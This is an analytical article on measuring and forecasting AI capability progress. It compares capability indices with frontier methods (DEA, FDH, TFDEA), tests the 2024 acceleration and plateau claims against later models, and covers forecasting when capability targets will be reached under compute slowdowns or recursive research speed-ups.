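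An index can compare models that have no tests in common, and it can continue after older tests saturate. It also combines several results for each model, so one lucky score matters less than it does on a frontier. Epoch AI requires results from at least four tests before assigning a model an index value.

Missing scores can still cause bias if they are not missing at random, for example if a developer publishes only the results that make its model look good. Epoch AI reduces this problem by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they are flattering.

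The larger weakness is that one number hides uneven progress. Suppose two invented models take three tests, each with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1:

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Images | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| New model, a year later | 88% | 88% | 50% | 1.1 |

The new model averages about 75%, and the capability that best fits its three scores is ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.1. That equals two years of progress at 0.55 units a year, but someone who uses models only for images has gained nothing.

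The index hides the lack of improvement on images, but a frontier can also mislead, because one stalled dimension can hide a sevenfold gain on the other two. Measured in odds, the old model has 1 on every dimension, while the new model has 7.3, 7.3 and 1. The new model dominates the old one, but the expansion factor is 1 because the result on images did not improve, so TFDEA would give the old model no rate.

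Unlike an index, the frontier analysis keeps the separate values. An analyst can report the slacks, which show the gains in coding and mathematics, or repeat the calculation without images for users who don't need them. With an index, the analyst has to go back to the individual tests and look for scores that differ from the predicted ones, such as the image score in this example, which is 50% instead of the predicted 75%.

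Ho and colleagues found such differences among real models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, as did Gemini models on GeoBench, a test that uses images. The researchers take this as weak evidence that developers concentrate on different abilities. A highly specialized model may also get a low ECI score even if it excels in its own field. A frontier would still include that model as long as no other model matched it there.

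The index also leaves out speed and price. The budget model GPT-5.6 Luna scores 156.2 points, which was the record five months earlier, but its low price does not affect the improvement rate of 14 points a year.

For these reasons, an index is best suited to measuring how fast the best models are improving across a broad set of tests. A frontier is more useful when buyers must choose between abilities, or between quality and cost. An analyst could also combine the two methods. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, covering models with scores on at least two tests in the field. Using these two indices and tasks per dollar as the three dimensions of a frontier would reduce the problem of missing scores while still showing the trade-offs.

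Such a frontier can show which models dominate others, but it can't give a yearly growth factor without a rule for converting points into multiples. A gain of 14 points a year is a factor of 7 if 5 points count as a doubling, but 2.6 if a doubling takes 10 points. A simpler approach is to set a few price limits, find the best index value available under each one at successive dates, and report the gains in points per year.

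## Testing whether the frontier and its rate are stable

A yearly rate is useful for forecasting only if the frontier keeps moving the way it did in the data. The frontier may move faster in some directions than in others, its overall speed may change, or new data may alter the estimates of past progress. Each of these possibilities needs its own test:

| What may be unstable | Test |
|---|---|
| The frontier's shape | Compare growth in several directions over the same period |
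| The rate | Fit a trend that can bend, and check whether it beats a straight line |
| Past estimates | Repeat the calculation with the data available at earlier dates, and again with revised scores |

The example with five invented models does badly on these stability tests. Its frontier grew at different speeds in different directions, and its TFDEA rate fell when the analysis covered one more year.

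### Coding and science scores at ten laboratories

Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, collected scores on SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond for 34 models that ten laboratories released between June 2024 and March 2026. Most of the scores came from the developers themselves. The correlation between the two tests was 0.72, and the fitted line was

GPQA score = 0.513 × SWE-bench score + 46.4

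Wang's formula treats two tests with this correlation as about 1.3 dimensions. But the correlation is weak evidence about the frontier's shape. Newer models tend to be better at both coding and science, which produces a positive correlation even if developers must trade one for the other at any given date.

Amin also fitted a separate line for each laboratory with enough models. Google's models gained 1.15 points on GPQA for each point on SWE-bench, and DeepSeek's gained 0.23. Amin attributes this fivefold difference to how the laboratories train their models, but it depends on very few models. Without Gemini 2.0 Flash, Google's slope drops to 0.57. Adding DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out after Amin's cutoff, raises DeepSeek's slope to 0.32. With both changes, the difference is less than twofold.

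One of the DeepSeek scores also looks doubtful. In Amin's table, V3 scores 75.9% on GPQA and the later reasoning model R1 scores only 71.5%, although R1 is 6.6 points ahead of V3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Amin describes Anthropic as swinging between coding and reasoning, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 falling 13 points below the line and Claude Opus 4.6 recovering. But Opus 4.6 came out 12 days before Sonnet 4.6, so the gap is a difference between two product lines rather than a change over time.

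As a check, Amin compared the line with five models released after the cutoff, and all five fell within the 95% prediction interval. That interval extends 16.2 points on either side of the line. For a model that scores 80% on SWE-bench, it runs from 71% to above 100%, so almost any recent model would have fallen within it.

A more direct test of shape uses the same table to measure how far each end of the frontier moved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best SWE-bench score at the end of 2024, and o1 had the best GPQA score:

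| Test | Best by end of 2024 | Best by March 2026 | Growth in score | Growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 49.0% | 80.9% | 1.65 times | 4.4 times |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.0% | 94.3% | 1.21 times | 4.7 times |

The odds factors are also the FDH expansion factors of the two older models. Both ends of the frontier moved about equally in odds, so it kept its shape on that scale, but the coding end moved much further in raw scores. The analyst therefore has to choose the scale before testing whether the shape is stable.

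Even when performance was measured in odds, the result did not hold. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.6% on SWE-bench and 94.2% on GPQA. Including it raises the coding factor from 4.4 to 7.4 but leaves the science factor at 4.7.

Claude Opus 5 scored 97% on SWE-bench in July, so the cluster of scores near 81% in Amin's earlier table was not the test's ceiling. The five best SWE-bench scores in that table lie within one point of each other, while the same models' GPQA scores span nine points. Amin had concluded that SWE-bench was becoming less useful for distinguishing the best models.

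A frontier can keep its shape on two dimensions while changing on a third. Two tests can show whether models improve at coding and science together, but not whether price, speed or recall from long texts keeps pace.

### The acceleration of 2024

If only the shape changes, separate rates for segments of the frontier may be enough. A change in overall speed requires a trend that varies over time. Epoch AI looked for such a change in the ECI, using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Seventeen of them set a record, and Epoch AI fitted this equation to their scores:

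index = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − t*)

Here t is time and t* is the date of the break. The index rises by b points a year before the break and by b + c afterwards, and the two lines meet at t*. Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates for t*, excluding those near either end of the data, and kept the one with the smallest total squared error.

The best-fitting breakpoint was 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after, a ratio of 1.85, which Epoch AI describes as a 90% acceleration. It also found a smaller acceleration of 40% in METR's time horizons, in October 2024.

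A line that can bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so the comparison needs a penalty for the extra flexibility. Epoch AI used two standard measures, AIC and BIC, which add such a penalty to the error. Lower values are better:

| Trend | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Line with one break | 43.6 | 47.0 |

In 2,000 random resamples of the records, the line with a break had the better AIC 90% of the time and the better BIC about 80% of the time. This is moderate evidence of acceleration, but it is somewhat weaker than it looks because both criteria penalize the break date as one ordinary parameter, even though searching thousands of dates gives more chances to fit noise. Counting the search as one more parameter would cut the BIC advantage from 3.4 to 0.6.

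The size and date of the speed-up are also uncertain, with 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 for the size and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Reasoning models could still explain the speed-up, even though OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, after the second interval ends. The equation fits a continuous line, so if reasoning models raised the record abruptly, the line would have to start climbing earlier to meet the higher scores. April 2024 is therefore the best place for a bend in the line, but it may not be when progress actually changed.

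A follow-up, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), allowed for a jump and compared eight curves, including a straight line, a line with a break, an exponential, and separate lines for reasoning and other models. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the AI models released before a cutoff, measured its errors on later models, mainly those released in the next six months, and then moved the cutoff forward one model at a time. This is a stricter test than fitting the whole series, because a flexible curve that follows noise will usually predict badly.

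Epoch AI applied the test to four measures:

- **Signs of acceleration.** The ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests all sped up. Across these three, the separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.
- **No sign of acceleration.** On WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working machine learning code without outside tools, a single straight line predicted best. There was only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break.

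The conclusions held for four ways of preparing the data, including one that prevents frequent releases from looking like faster progress. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not establish a precise growth rate. The winning curve also benefits from hindsight, since few forecasters in June 2024 would have thought to fit a separate line to reasoning models.

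The acceleration may not extend to other kinds of work, since the three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics. Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily in these fields because a computer can check the answers.

### Old estimates and new data

By September 2026, Epoch AI had added models and revised its scores. Its rate of 14 points a year since September 2024 lies within the earlier interval of 13 to 18 for the period after the break. A line fitted to the revised scores of the nine records from September 2024 to December 2025 rises by 13.1 points a year, and adding the four records from 2026 increases the slope to 14.2.

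Individual scores changed more than the trend did. Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in the earlier table, but GPT-5.2 is slightly ahead in the September table.

The two tables also differ on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which affects the estimated date of the break. The earlier table gives it 132.3 points and a May 2024 release date, which made it a record holder. The September table lists two versions, one from May with 127.2 points and one from September with 132.7, so the earlier table apparently paired the later version's score with the earlier version's date. After correcting this, Claude 3.5 Sonnet holds the record from June, and the acceleration remains, with the best break moving by only about five weeks, to mid-May.

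The index is stable partly because its scale fixes the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 at 20 points. The models came out 413 days apart, so the gain between them is 17.7 points a year in every edition. If a revision doubled the estimated difference in capability between them, the gap would stay at 20 points and the other gaps on the scale would shrink. Comparing ratios across editions, such as the rate after the break divided by the rate before it, is a better check because rescaling doesn't affect them.

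### The case for a plateau

An acceleration in the past doesn't rule out a slowdown ahead. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a preprint from February, argued that METR's data fit a coming plateau about as plausibly as continued exponential growth. METR had tried an S-shaped curve and found that its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down, lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted

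time horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂)

to 15 record-setting models. Here σ is the logistic curve and γ is the ceiling. Their inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they wrote.

They also proposed a model with two sources of progress:

time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base term represents the underlying language model, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. Each term follows its own logistic curve. In this account, gains from larger models and more data were running out when reasoning training was introduced and kept total growth going. The estimated inflection points are 21 November 2024 for the base term and 6 June 2026 for the reasoning term. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, unless another breakthrough adds a third source of growth.

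Ge and colleagues compared the curves by their squared errors in minutes. The square root gives a typical error:

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27 | 5 |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible splines | 512 | 23 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 |

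The last row shows why this comparison is unreliable. The model with two exponentials becomes METR's exponential when its reasoning term is zero, so it would fit at least as well if both had minimized the same error. But METR minimized errors in the logarithm of the time horizon, Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to success on individual tasks, and only the single logistic curve was fitted by minimizing the quantity in the table.

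Fitting in minutes instead of logarithms also gives the latest models almost all the influence on the fit. Predicting double GPT-4's horizon of about 5 minutes adds about 29 to the sum of squared errors, while being 10% off for GPT-5, at 137 minutes, adds 188. The early inflection point therefore depends mostly on the last few models.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They list four limitations:

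- They tested the curves on the same data they used to fit them, and their models have more parameters than METR's.
- The different fitting methods make the errors hard to compare.
- Nobody has validated the assumption that base ability and reasoning multiply.
- Two components leave out many other causes of progress, such as better training data.

The paper presents the plateau as an alternative worth considering and calls continued exponential growth plausible. A later version for ICML, a machine learning conference, has the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract makes the same argument from the same inflection point.

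Ge and colleagues prove in the preprint that a product of evenly spaced logistic curves grows exponentially at first and eventually levels off. But the growth rate of such a product can only fall, because each component slows as it approaches its ceiling. That conflicts with the acceleration of 2024. The two-part model avoids the conflict by switching reasoning on partway through, so the acceleration comes from the switch, which the theorem doesn't cover.

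Later models are strong evidence against the single logistic curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which here is in early June 2025. METR measured o3 at 91 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 at 137 minutes in August, so the level in early June was around 100 minutes and the implied ceiling is a little over three hours. The most recent of the 15 models is GPT-5.1 Codex Max, from 19 November 2025. Five days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, whose time horizon METR estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes. The 95% interval starts at 1 hour 49 minutes, so this estimate alone could not refute the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours in February 2026, makes the ceiling very hard to defend, even if the true value is nearer the 7 hours that METR got from its private tasks.

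The two-part model is harder to test because it predicts a slowdown only from mid-2026. Its forecast for the period before then was too low. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5.1 Codex Max's 162 minutes would have given about 3.5 hours in February 2026, and the two-part model's forecast was close to that trend. Since then, the time horizon has become less informative. GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3 hours in July looks like a standstill, but METR doesn't consider that measurement robust. The ECI shows no slowdown, since GPT-6 Astra's score in early September was close to the existing trend, but the three months since June are a short time to look for a plateau.

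Independent work supports Ge and colleagues' more modest claim that a good fit to past data doesn't identify the right curve. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an online reanalysis of METR's task results, fitted a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a saturating curve to the logarithm of the time horizon. All four fitted equally well but gave different forecasts.

### Jumps in electronic components

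All of these curves are smooth, but frontiers often move in jumps. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, measured this with 1.74 million product records from the electronic component distributors DigiKey and Mouser. They first studied 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each, they took the 99th percentile of each year's products and defined the frontier as the best such value so far. They called an advance substantial if the frontier had risen by a factor of more than 1.26 since the previous year with enough data.

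Grouping advances in consecutive years into episodes gives 63 episodes, of which 49 (77.8%) lasted a single observed year. This share stayed between 72% and 83% across a wide range of thresholds. In 73 three-year windows that began with an advance, the first gain made up an average of 79.3% of the three-year improvement, measured in logarithms, compared with the 33% expected under steady growth.

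Such jumps make a yearly average depend on the dates chosen. Suppose a frontier stays flat for two years, quadruples in the third and then repeats the pattern. Its long-run growth factor is the cube root of 4, or about 1.59 a year. A two-year window gives a yearly factor of 2 if it contains a jump and 1 if it doesn't, while a one-year window gives 4 or 1. An analyst who starts the series just before a jump can therefore overstate the rate.

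The two percentages don't show that jumps follow any special pattern. If each capability had an independent 22% chance every year of a fixed-size advance and otherwise stood still, 78% of episodes would last one year, and the first gain would supply about 80% of the improvement in a three-year window. These are almost exactly the observed figures. M'Hamdi and Jeong likewise say that establishing a mechanism would require comparisons with models of smooth progress and of rare events.

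The measurements have other weaknesses. A record that can never fall rises in steps even when the underlying yearly values fluctuate. Years with fewer than 40 usable products are excluded, so an apparent one-year gain can cover several calendar years. The researchers also chose the 29 capabilities by hand.

Jumps would be less of a problem if forecasters could predict them. M'Hamdi and Jeong tested this on 204 capabilities by predicting whether each would advance substantially in a given year. One model used four facts about the frontier's history, including its recent growth and the time since the last advance. A second model added 20 indicators of the wider market, such as competition between manufacturers and changes in the range of products on sale. They tested both models on each year from 2005 to 2023, training them only on earlier years.

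The extra indicators made the predictions worse. The researchers scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen case with an advance above a randomly chosen case without one, so guessing scores 0.5. Adding the indicators lowered the AUC by 0.042 on average (95% interval 0.015 to 0.074), with declines in 15 of the 19 years. The larger model was also overconfident. When it predicted a 30% to 40% chance of an advance, one followed only 10% of the time.

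Sparse data probably contributed, since the earliest models had as few as 55 training cases and there were only four advances in 2009. The market data also lacked prices and sales. The result is a reason not to add indicators to a forecast just because they seem relevant, though it doesn't show that advances are unpredictable. An advance also did not become more likely as the wait for it grew. Advances showed a weak tendency to become less likely, which disappeared after the researchers allowed for slow changes in how often advances occurred.

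### Counting attempts and counting years

In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) measured the wait between records by counting attempts instead of years. They studied 6.8 million solutions to 6,700 tasks in nine systems, including superconductors, protein structures, data science competitions and Formula 1 racing. The AI data covered 385 tasks and 10,439 algorithms from Papers with Code, a website that collected published results.

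Three patterns appeared in all nine systems:

- **Waiting times were heavy-tailed.** Most records followed soon after another, but a few waits were so long that they contained most of the attempts.
- **Records became rarer, but slowly.** Their number grew less than in proportion to the attempts, but faster than it would if every attempt were an independent random draw.
- **Waits were correlated.** The more attempts had passed since the last record, the longer the next one tended to take.

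Yin and Wang explain these patterns with a model in which a solution has many components. A radical attempt replaces all of them at random. An incremental attempt changes one component of the best solution so far, and after a success the search moves on to the next component. A component that nobody has worked on is easy to improve, so one record quickly leads to others. Once the search reaches a component that is already good, the next record takes a long time.

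In this model the number of records after n attempts grows roughly as n / ln n. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 would have these effects:

| Assumption | Number of records multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Every attempt is an independent random draw | 1.4 |
| Yin and Wang's model | 6.7 |
| Every attempt has the same chance of a record | 10 |

The correlated waits also limit how much a longer series helps. If records were independent, the relative uncertainty in their number would shrink as they accumulated. In Yin and Wang's data, the differences between tasks grew about as fast as the average number of records. Two tasks in the same field can therefore progress at very different speeds for a long time, and their average rate may not be accurate for either task.

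These results measure how often records occur, so a gain of a tenth of a point counts as much as a doubling. They therefore don't translate directly into a yearly growth factor. The AI series are also short, averaging 27 attempts per task, compared with about 2,800 in the competitions on the data science site Kaggle.

Progress can follow different trends when measured per attempt and per year. Suppose records are set on attempts 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, so each wait is twice as long as the one before. Progress per attempt is slowing sharply, but if the total number of attempts doubles every year, a new record still arrives every year. If every attempt instead had the same chance of setting a record, the same growth in attempts would make records twice as frequent each year, even though they had not become easier to find. A steady yearly rate may therefore depend on growing effort, in which case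 it would fall if effort stopped growing.

The length of the time unit also affects how steady progress appears. The 13 ECI records from September 2024 to June 2026 came between 16 and 104 days apart. Yearly data would show continuous progress, while monthly data would show many months without any. The index also rose more evenly than the component frontiers. Its largest single gain, from o1-mini to o1, made up 23% of the total rise. The index is smoother partly because it averages about 40 tests, so a jump on one has little effect. On ARC-AGI-3 alone, the record in the standard harness rose about eightfold between July and September 2026.

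## Forecasting when a capability target will be reached

TFDEA forecasts a date by turning the rate calculation round. A yearly rate comes from a known expansion factor and a known interval. For a target that no model has reached, the factor and the rate are known and the interval is the unknown. The procedure has five steps:

1. State the target vector, with a value for every dimension.
2. Draw a line from the origin to the target and find where it crosses the latest frontier.
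3. Divide the target by that point. The result, φ, is the expansion that the frontier still needs.
4. Divide the logarithm of φ by the logarithm of the yearly rate γ to get the wait in years.
5. Add the wait to the effective date of the frontier point.

As a formula, this is

forecast date = effective date + ln φ / ln γ

Lee and Lee get φ from a "super-efficiency" calculation, which compares the target only with existing products. The linear program then gives the target a factor below 1, and φ is the inverse of that factor.

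### A worked target

Suppose the target for the five invented models is 12-hour tasks at 12 standard tasks per dollar, or (12, 12). In year 2, the line from the origin to the target crosses the DEA frontier at (7, 7), so φ is 12/7, or 1.71. The point (7, 7) is also B's comparison point, and its effective date is 1.83. At the mean rate of 1.34, reaching the target takes 1.8 years from that date, so the forecast is year 3.7.

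| Frontier | Frontier point | Expansion needed | Effective date | Yearly rate | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEA, mean rate | (7, 7) | 1.71 | 1.83 | 1.34 | 3.7 |
| DEA, slowest rate | (7, 7) | 1.71 | 1.83 | 1.15 | 5.6 |
| DEA, fastest rate | (7, 7) | 1.71 | 1.83 | 1.50 | 3.2 |
| FDH, mean rate | (6, 6) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.29 | 4.7 |

The choice of frontier alone moves the forecast date by a year. About 0.7 years of the difference come from the starting point, because FDH begins later and further from the target, and the other 0.3 come from FDH's lower rate. The FDH date is better supported because no buyer can get 7-hour tasks by blending D and E.

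Smaller choices also change the forecast. Weighting Lim and Anderson's local rates by the shares of D and E gives a rate of 1.29 and a DEA forecast of year 4.0. Using a fixed date of year 2 and its lower mean rate gives a forecast of year 4.6.

The formula can also be used to test a plan. In an example from Lim and colleagues, a company in 2011 plans a product for 2013 that is 1.67 times as good as the current frontier. If the frontier improves by 15% a year, it will take 3.7 years to reach that level. Counting from 2011 gives a forecast of late 2014, so the plan is aggressive. But two blends tie at the frontier point, with effective dates of about 2010.4 and 2008.5. Counting from the first gives 2014. Counting from the second gives 2012, which would make the plan look easy. The same kind of tie gives the F-14 fighter a forecast of either 1977 or 1980.

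Another odd consequence of effective dates is that the DEA forecast for (12, 12) stays at 3.7 if no new model appears in year 3 or year 4, even after year 3.7 has passed. With a fixed date, the forecast moves from 4.6 to 6.9 if no new model appears in year 3. A forecaster who uses effective dates should at least rule out every date that has passed without a model meeting the target.

### From one date to a range of dates

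A single date doesn't show how much the forecast depends on these choices, so it is better to repeat the calculation many times with different inputs and report the spread of results. Pimpale and colleagues resampled their data 10,000 times and used each sample to forecast when models would reach a 90% success rate on SWE-bench Verified and on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. The median of these dates may differ from the forecast based on the full data.

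For a frontier, each repetition can vary four things:

- **Scores.** Redraw every score within its measurement error. If E's true task length is 6 hours instead of 8, the DEA forecast for (12, 12) moves from 3.7 to 4.2. If it is 10 hours, the forecast is 3.0.
- **Models.** Draw a new set of models, or leave out one at a time. Dropping A, B or C from the mean rate gives 4.2, 3.7 or 3.3.
- **Analyst's choices.** Vary the dimensions, the first and last dates of the series and the type of frontier.
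- **The future rate.** Let the rate change after the data end, since the frontier has sped up before.

The first three cover uncertainty about the past. The fourth often matters most, and resampling can't supply it, because no sample of old models contains a change that hasn't happened yet. Suppose the frontier keeps its rate for one more year after the effective date, and then the logarithm of the rate halves or doubles:

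| Frontier | Rate continues | Rate halves after a year | Rate doubles after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEA | 3.7 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| FDH | 4.7 | 6.4 | 3.8 |

A slowdown delays the target by twice as much as an equal speed-up brings it forward. The distribution of forecast dates therefore has a long late tail, and its mean is later than its median. A median with 10th and 90th percentiles describes the forecast better than a mean with a symmetric margin of error.

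Some repetitions will produce no date, for example because the frontier stops moving. Leaving them out makes the target look closer and more certain. If a fifth of the repetitions never reach the target, the median across all repetitions is the date by which 62.5% of the others have reached it. The forecast should report the share that never reach the target separately.

The wait is ln φ divided by ln γ, so a 10% error in ln γ changes the wait by about 10%. That is about two months on a wait of two years and two years on a wait of 20. The Boeing 787-9 was only 4.5% beyond the airliner frontier of 2007, but that frontier moved so slowly that the plane's forecast date was in the 2020s. Two tie-breaking rules gave average gains of 0.20% and 0.21% a year, and that difference moved the forecast from 2024.3 to 2022.4. AI frontiers move much faster, so measurement errors shift forecasts by fewer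 years, but a change in trend can still make a forecast badly wrong.

The resulting percentages depend on how often the forecaster samples each choice, and they leave out any source of error the forecaster did not vary, so they are not strictly probabilities.

### Targets that are hard to date

The line to (12, 12) crosses the frontier between D and E, where the data provide some evidence of the trade-off between task length and price. A target of 20-hour tasks at one task per dollar lies in a direction where there are no models. The line to it meets the frontier at (8, 0.4), on the vertical part below E. The frontier must expand by a factor of 2.5 to reach this target, which would happen shortly after year 5 at the mean rate and at year 8.4 at the rate of C, the nearest old model.

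Both dates may be too late. E completes 6 tasks per dollar and the target requires only one, so a developer could spend much more per task than E does to complete longer tasks. The data contain no example of this, so we can't estimate how many hours it would add. The vertical part of the frontier is based only on the assumption of free disposal, and any forecast that depends on it should include a warning.

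If price is an input, a target cheaper than every existing model gets no date, just as D had no factor against the year 0 models. *Technology Forecasting Using DEA in the Presence of Infeasibility* (Lim, 2018) modifies the calculation so that these targets get a date and other targets keep their usual scores. In a test on liquid crystal displays, the modified calculation gave reasonable forecasts for the targets that previously had none.

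When a target is close to a test's maximum score, the forecast also depends heavily on the assumed maximum. If the odds of success grow 5.8-fold a year, as they did on SWE-bench Verified, a rise from 90% to 95% takes about five months. But if 4% of the questions are faulty, so that a perfect model scores 96%, the same rise requires going from 94% to 99% on the sound questions, which means raising the odds from 15 to 95. At the same growth rate, that takes a little over a year, and the model never reaches 97% on the full test. Pimpale and colleagues assumed a maximum of 100% for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, and any lower maximum would make their forecast dates for reaching 90% later.

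The forecast also depends on whether a single model must meet every target value. For example, the target might be 8-hour tasks at 12 tasks per dollar. By year 2, model E handles 8-hour tasks and model D completes 12 tasks per dollar, but no model does both. The forecast date for a model that does both is year 2.8 with DEA and year 4.7 with FDH. Anyone who forecasts each dimension from its own record and takes the later date will wrongly conclude that the target has already been reached.

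An exascale supercomputer, which performs a billion billion operations a second, was a joint target because it needed better energy efficiency and far more parallel processing as well as more speed. A trend in speed alone would have ignored energy use. *Technological Forecasting of Supercomputer Development* (Lim, Anderson and Shott, 2014) used TFDEA to forecast that an exascale machine would arrive between early 2021 and late 2022, using either of two designs.

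### What the target stands for

Most people want to know when AI will be able to do some kind of work, rather than when models will reach a given test score. A score can stand in for that ability only if the forecaster states how the two are related.

Suppose a company wants a model that fixes 80% of its software bugs without help, or odds of 4 to 1. It tests current models and finds that their odds of fixing its bugs are a quarter of their odds on SWE-bench Verified, perhaps because its code is messier. The target on SWE-bench Verified is then odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. If the odds grow 5.8-fold a year, this correction adds more than nine months to the forecast. If the true ratio is a tenth, the correction is almost 16 months. The company should measure the ratio for models released at different times, because a ratio that changes over time would change the growth rate as well as the target.

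*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow abilities, such as optimizing AI research benchmarks, from broad ones that are useful across the economy. If developers improve the narrow abilities faster, a forecast based on those benchmarks will be too early for the broad ones.

A target also has to specify the harness. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that scores on SWE-bench Verified would reach 54% by January 2026 with their simple harness and 87% with the best public ones. Under these forecasts, a target of 80% would already be met by that date with the best public harnesses, but would still be 26 points away with the simple one.

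A forecast also depends on whether time horizons are measured in working time or calendar time. Ho and colleagues extended their capability trend to October 2028, when it reaches 4.4 units, and converted this to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their equation converts 4.4 units to about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of work around the clock or 48 working weeks of 40 hours, so their weeks apparently include nights and weekends. A month has 167 hours of working time but 730 calendar hours. If the time horizon doubles every four months, confusing the two shifts the forecast date by more than eight months.

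Larger disagreements come from forecasting different events under one name. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked, separate three stages:

1. A system with the ability exists, probably inside the company that built it.
2. Widely used products or workflows include it.
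3. It measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security.

The gaps between the stages can be long. Factories in the United States began to adopt electricity two to four decades before productivity gains appeared across the sector. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so gaps that long may not recur. Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Frontier methods can address only the first stage, because test scores contain no information about how quickly employers will change the way they work.

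### Extending the trend or modelling its causes

All the forecasts so far assume that a past rate of progress will continue, or change by some chosen amount, without explaining what causes that rate. The argument for this is that a trend reflects the combined effect of everything that drives progress, including bigger computers, better algorithms and the help that AI systems already give researchers, so the forecaster doesn't have to measure these causes or know how they interact.

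There is some evidence for it. Pimpale and colleagues tested six ways of predicting the scores of the best models from earlier data. They predicted either from release date or from the computing power used in training, and either directly or through a general measure of ability:

| Route to the test score | Typical error from release date | Typical error from computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 points | 11.9 points |
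| Through Arena ratings | 9.5 points | 19.7 points |
| Through a common factor in the tests | 8.2 points | 10.5 points |

Release date predicted ability better than computing power did in two of the three comparisons, including the one with the most accurate forecast. It tracks several causes of a model's ability, including computing power, though it has no causal effect itself. Its advantage depends on those causes continuing to grow together, as they did in the period tested.

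The main argument for modelling the causes is that they may not. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from two assumptions. A model's time horizon depends on its training computation multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, and researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also takes computing power. If the time horizon and computing power have both grown at constant rates, it follows that

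future growth of the time horizon = future growth of computing power × (past growth of the time horizon / past growth of computing power)

with all growth measured in logarithms. If computing power grows half as fast, the doubling time of the time horizon doubles.

They applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. A one-month time horizon at 50% success then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. The delay is longer for harder targets because more of the wait falls in the slow period. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 7 months for three years and every 14 months after that. A target six doublings away arrives 6 months late, and a target ten doublings away arrives 34 months late.

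A defender of extrapolation can object that two series that both grow exponentially will look proportional whether or not one causes the other. Whitfill and colleagues looked for separate evidence in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, whose members differ in size but share the same algorithms. Within each family, the logarithm of the time horizon rose with the logarithm of training computation, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation left after accounting for the family and the test. They don't consider this evidence decisive, because it covers only two families and the line flattens slightly at the top.

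The starting rate also affects forecasts for near targets more than the slowdown does. The 2029 date comes from a doubling time of seven months, measured over 2019 to 2025. If the time horizon instead doubles every four months from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, it reaches a working month of 167 hours in about May 2027, before the projected slowdown begins.

### When AI speeds up AI research

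Whitfill and colleagues assume that computing power, not research labour, limits the discovery of better algorithms. This excludes the possibility that AI systems do so much of the research that progress becomes self-reinforcing, which is the main focus of other models.

Cunningham and colleagues ask how the pace of discovery changes when algorithms become 1% more efficient. It changes for two reasons. First, past discoveries make the next ones easier or, more often, harder to find. Second, better algorithms produce more capable AI systems, which speed up research. If the two effects together raise the pace by more than 1%, progress keeps accelerating even without more staff or computing power. If the first effect contributes 0.4% and the second 0.5%, the total is 0.9%, and growth gradually slows unless other inputs increase.

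They convert this condition to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each extra point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their rough estimate since the launch of coding agents is about 9%, with signs that the effect is getting stronger. Progress could still speed up below the threshold because companies keep adding computing power. The threshold concerns only whether acceleration would continue without that added power. METR (2026), a July note by two of the same authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and says that a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

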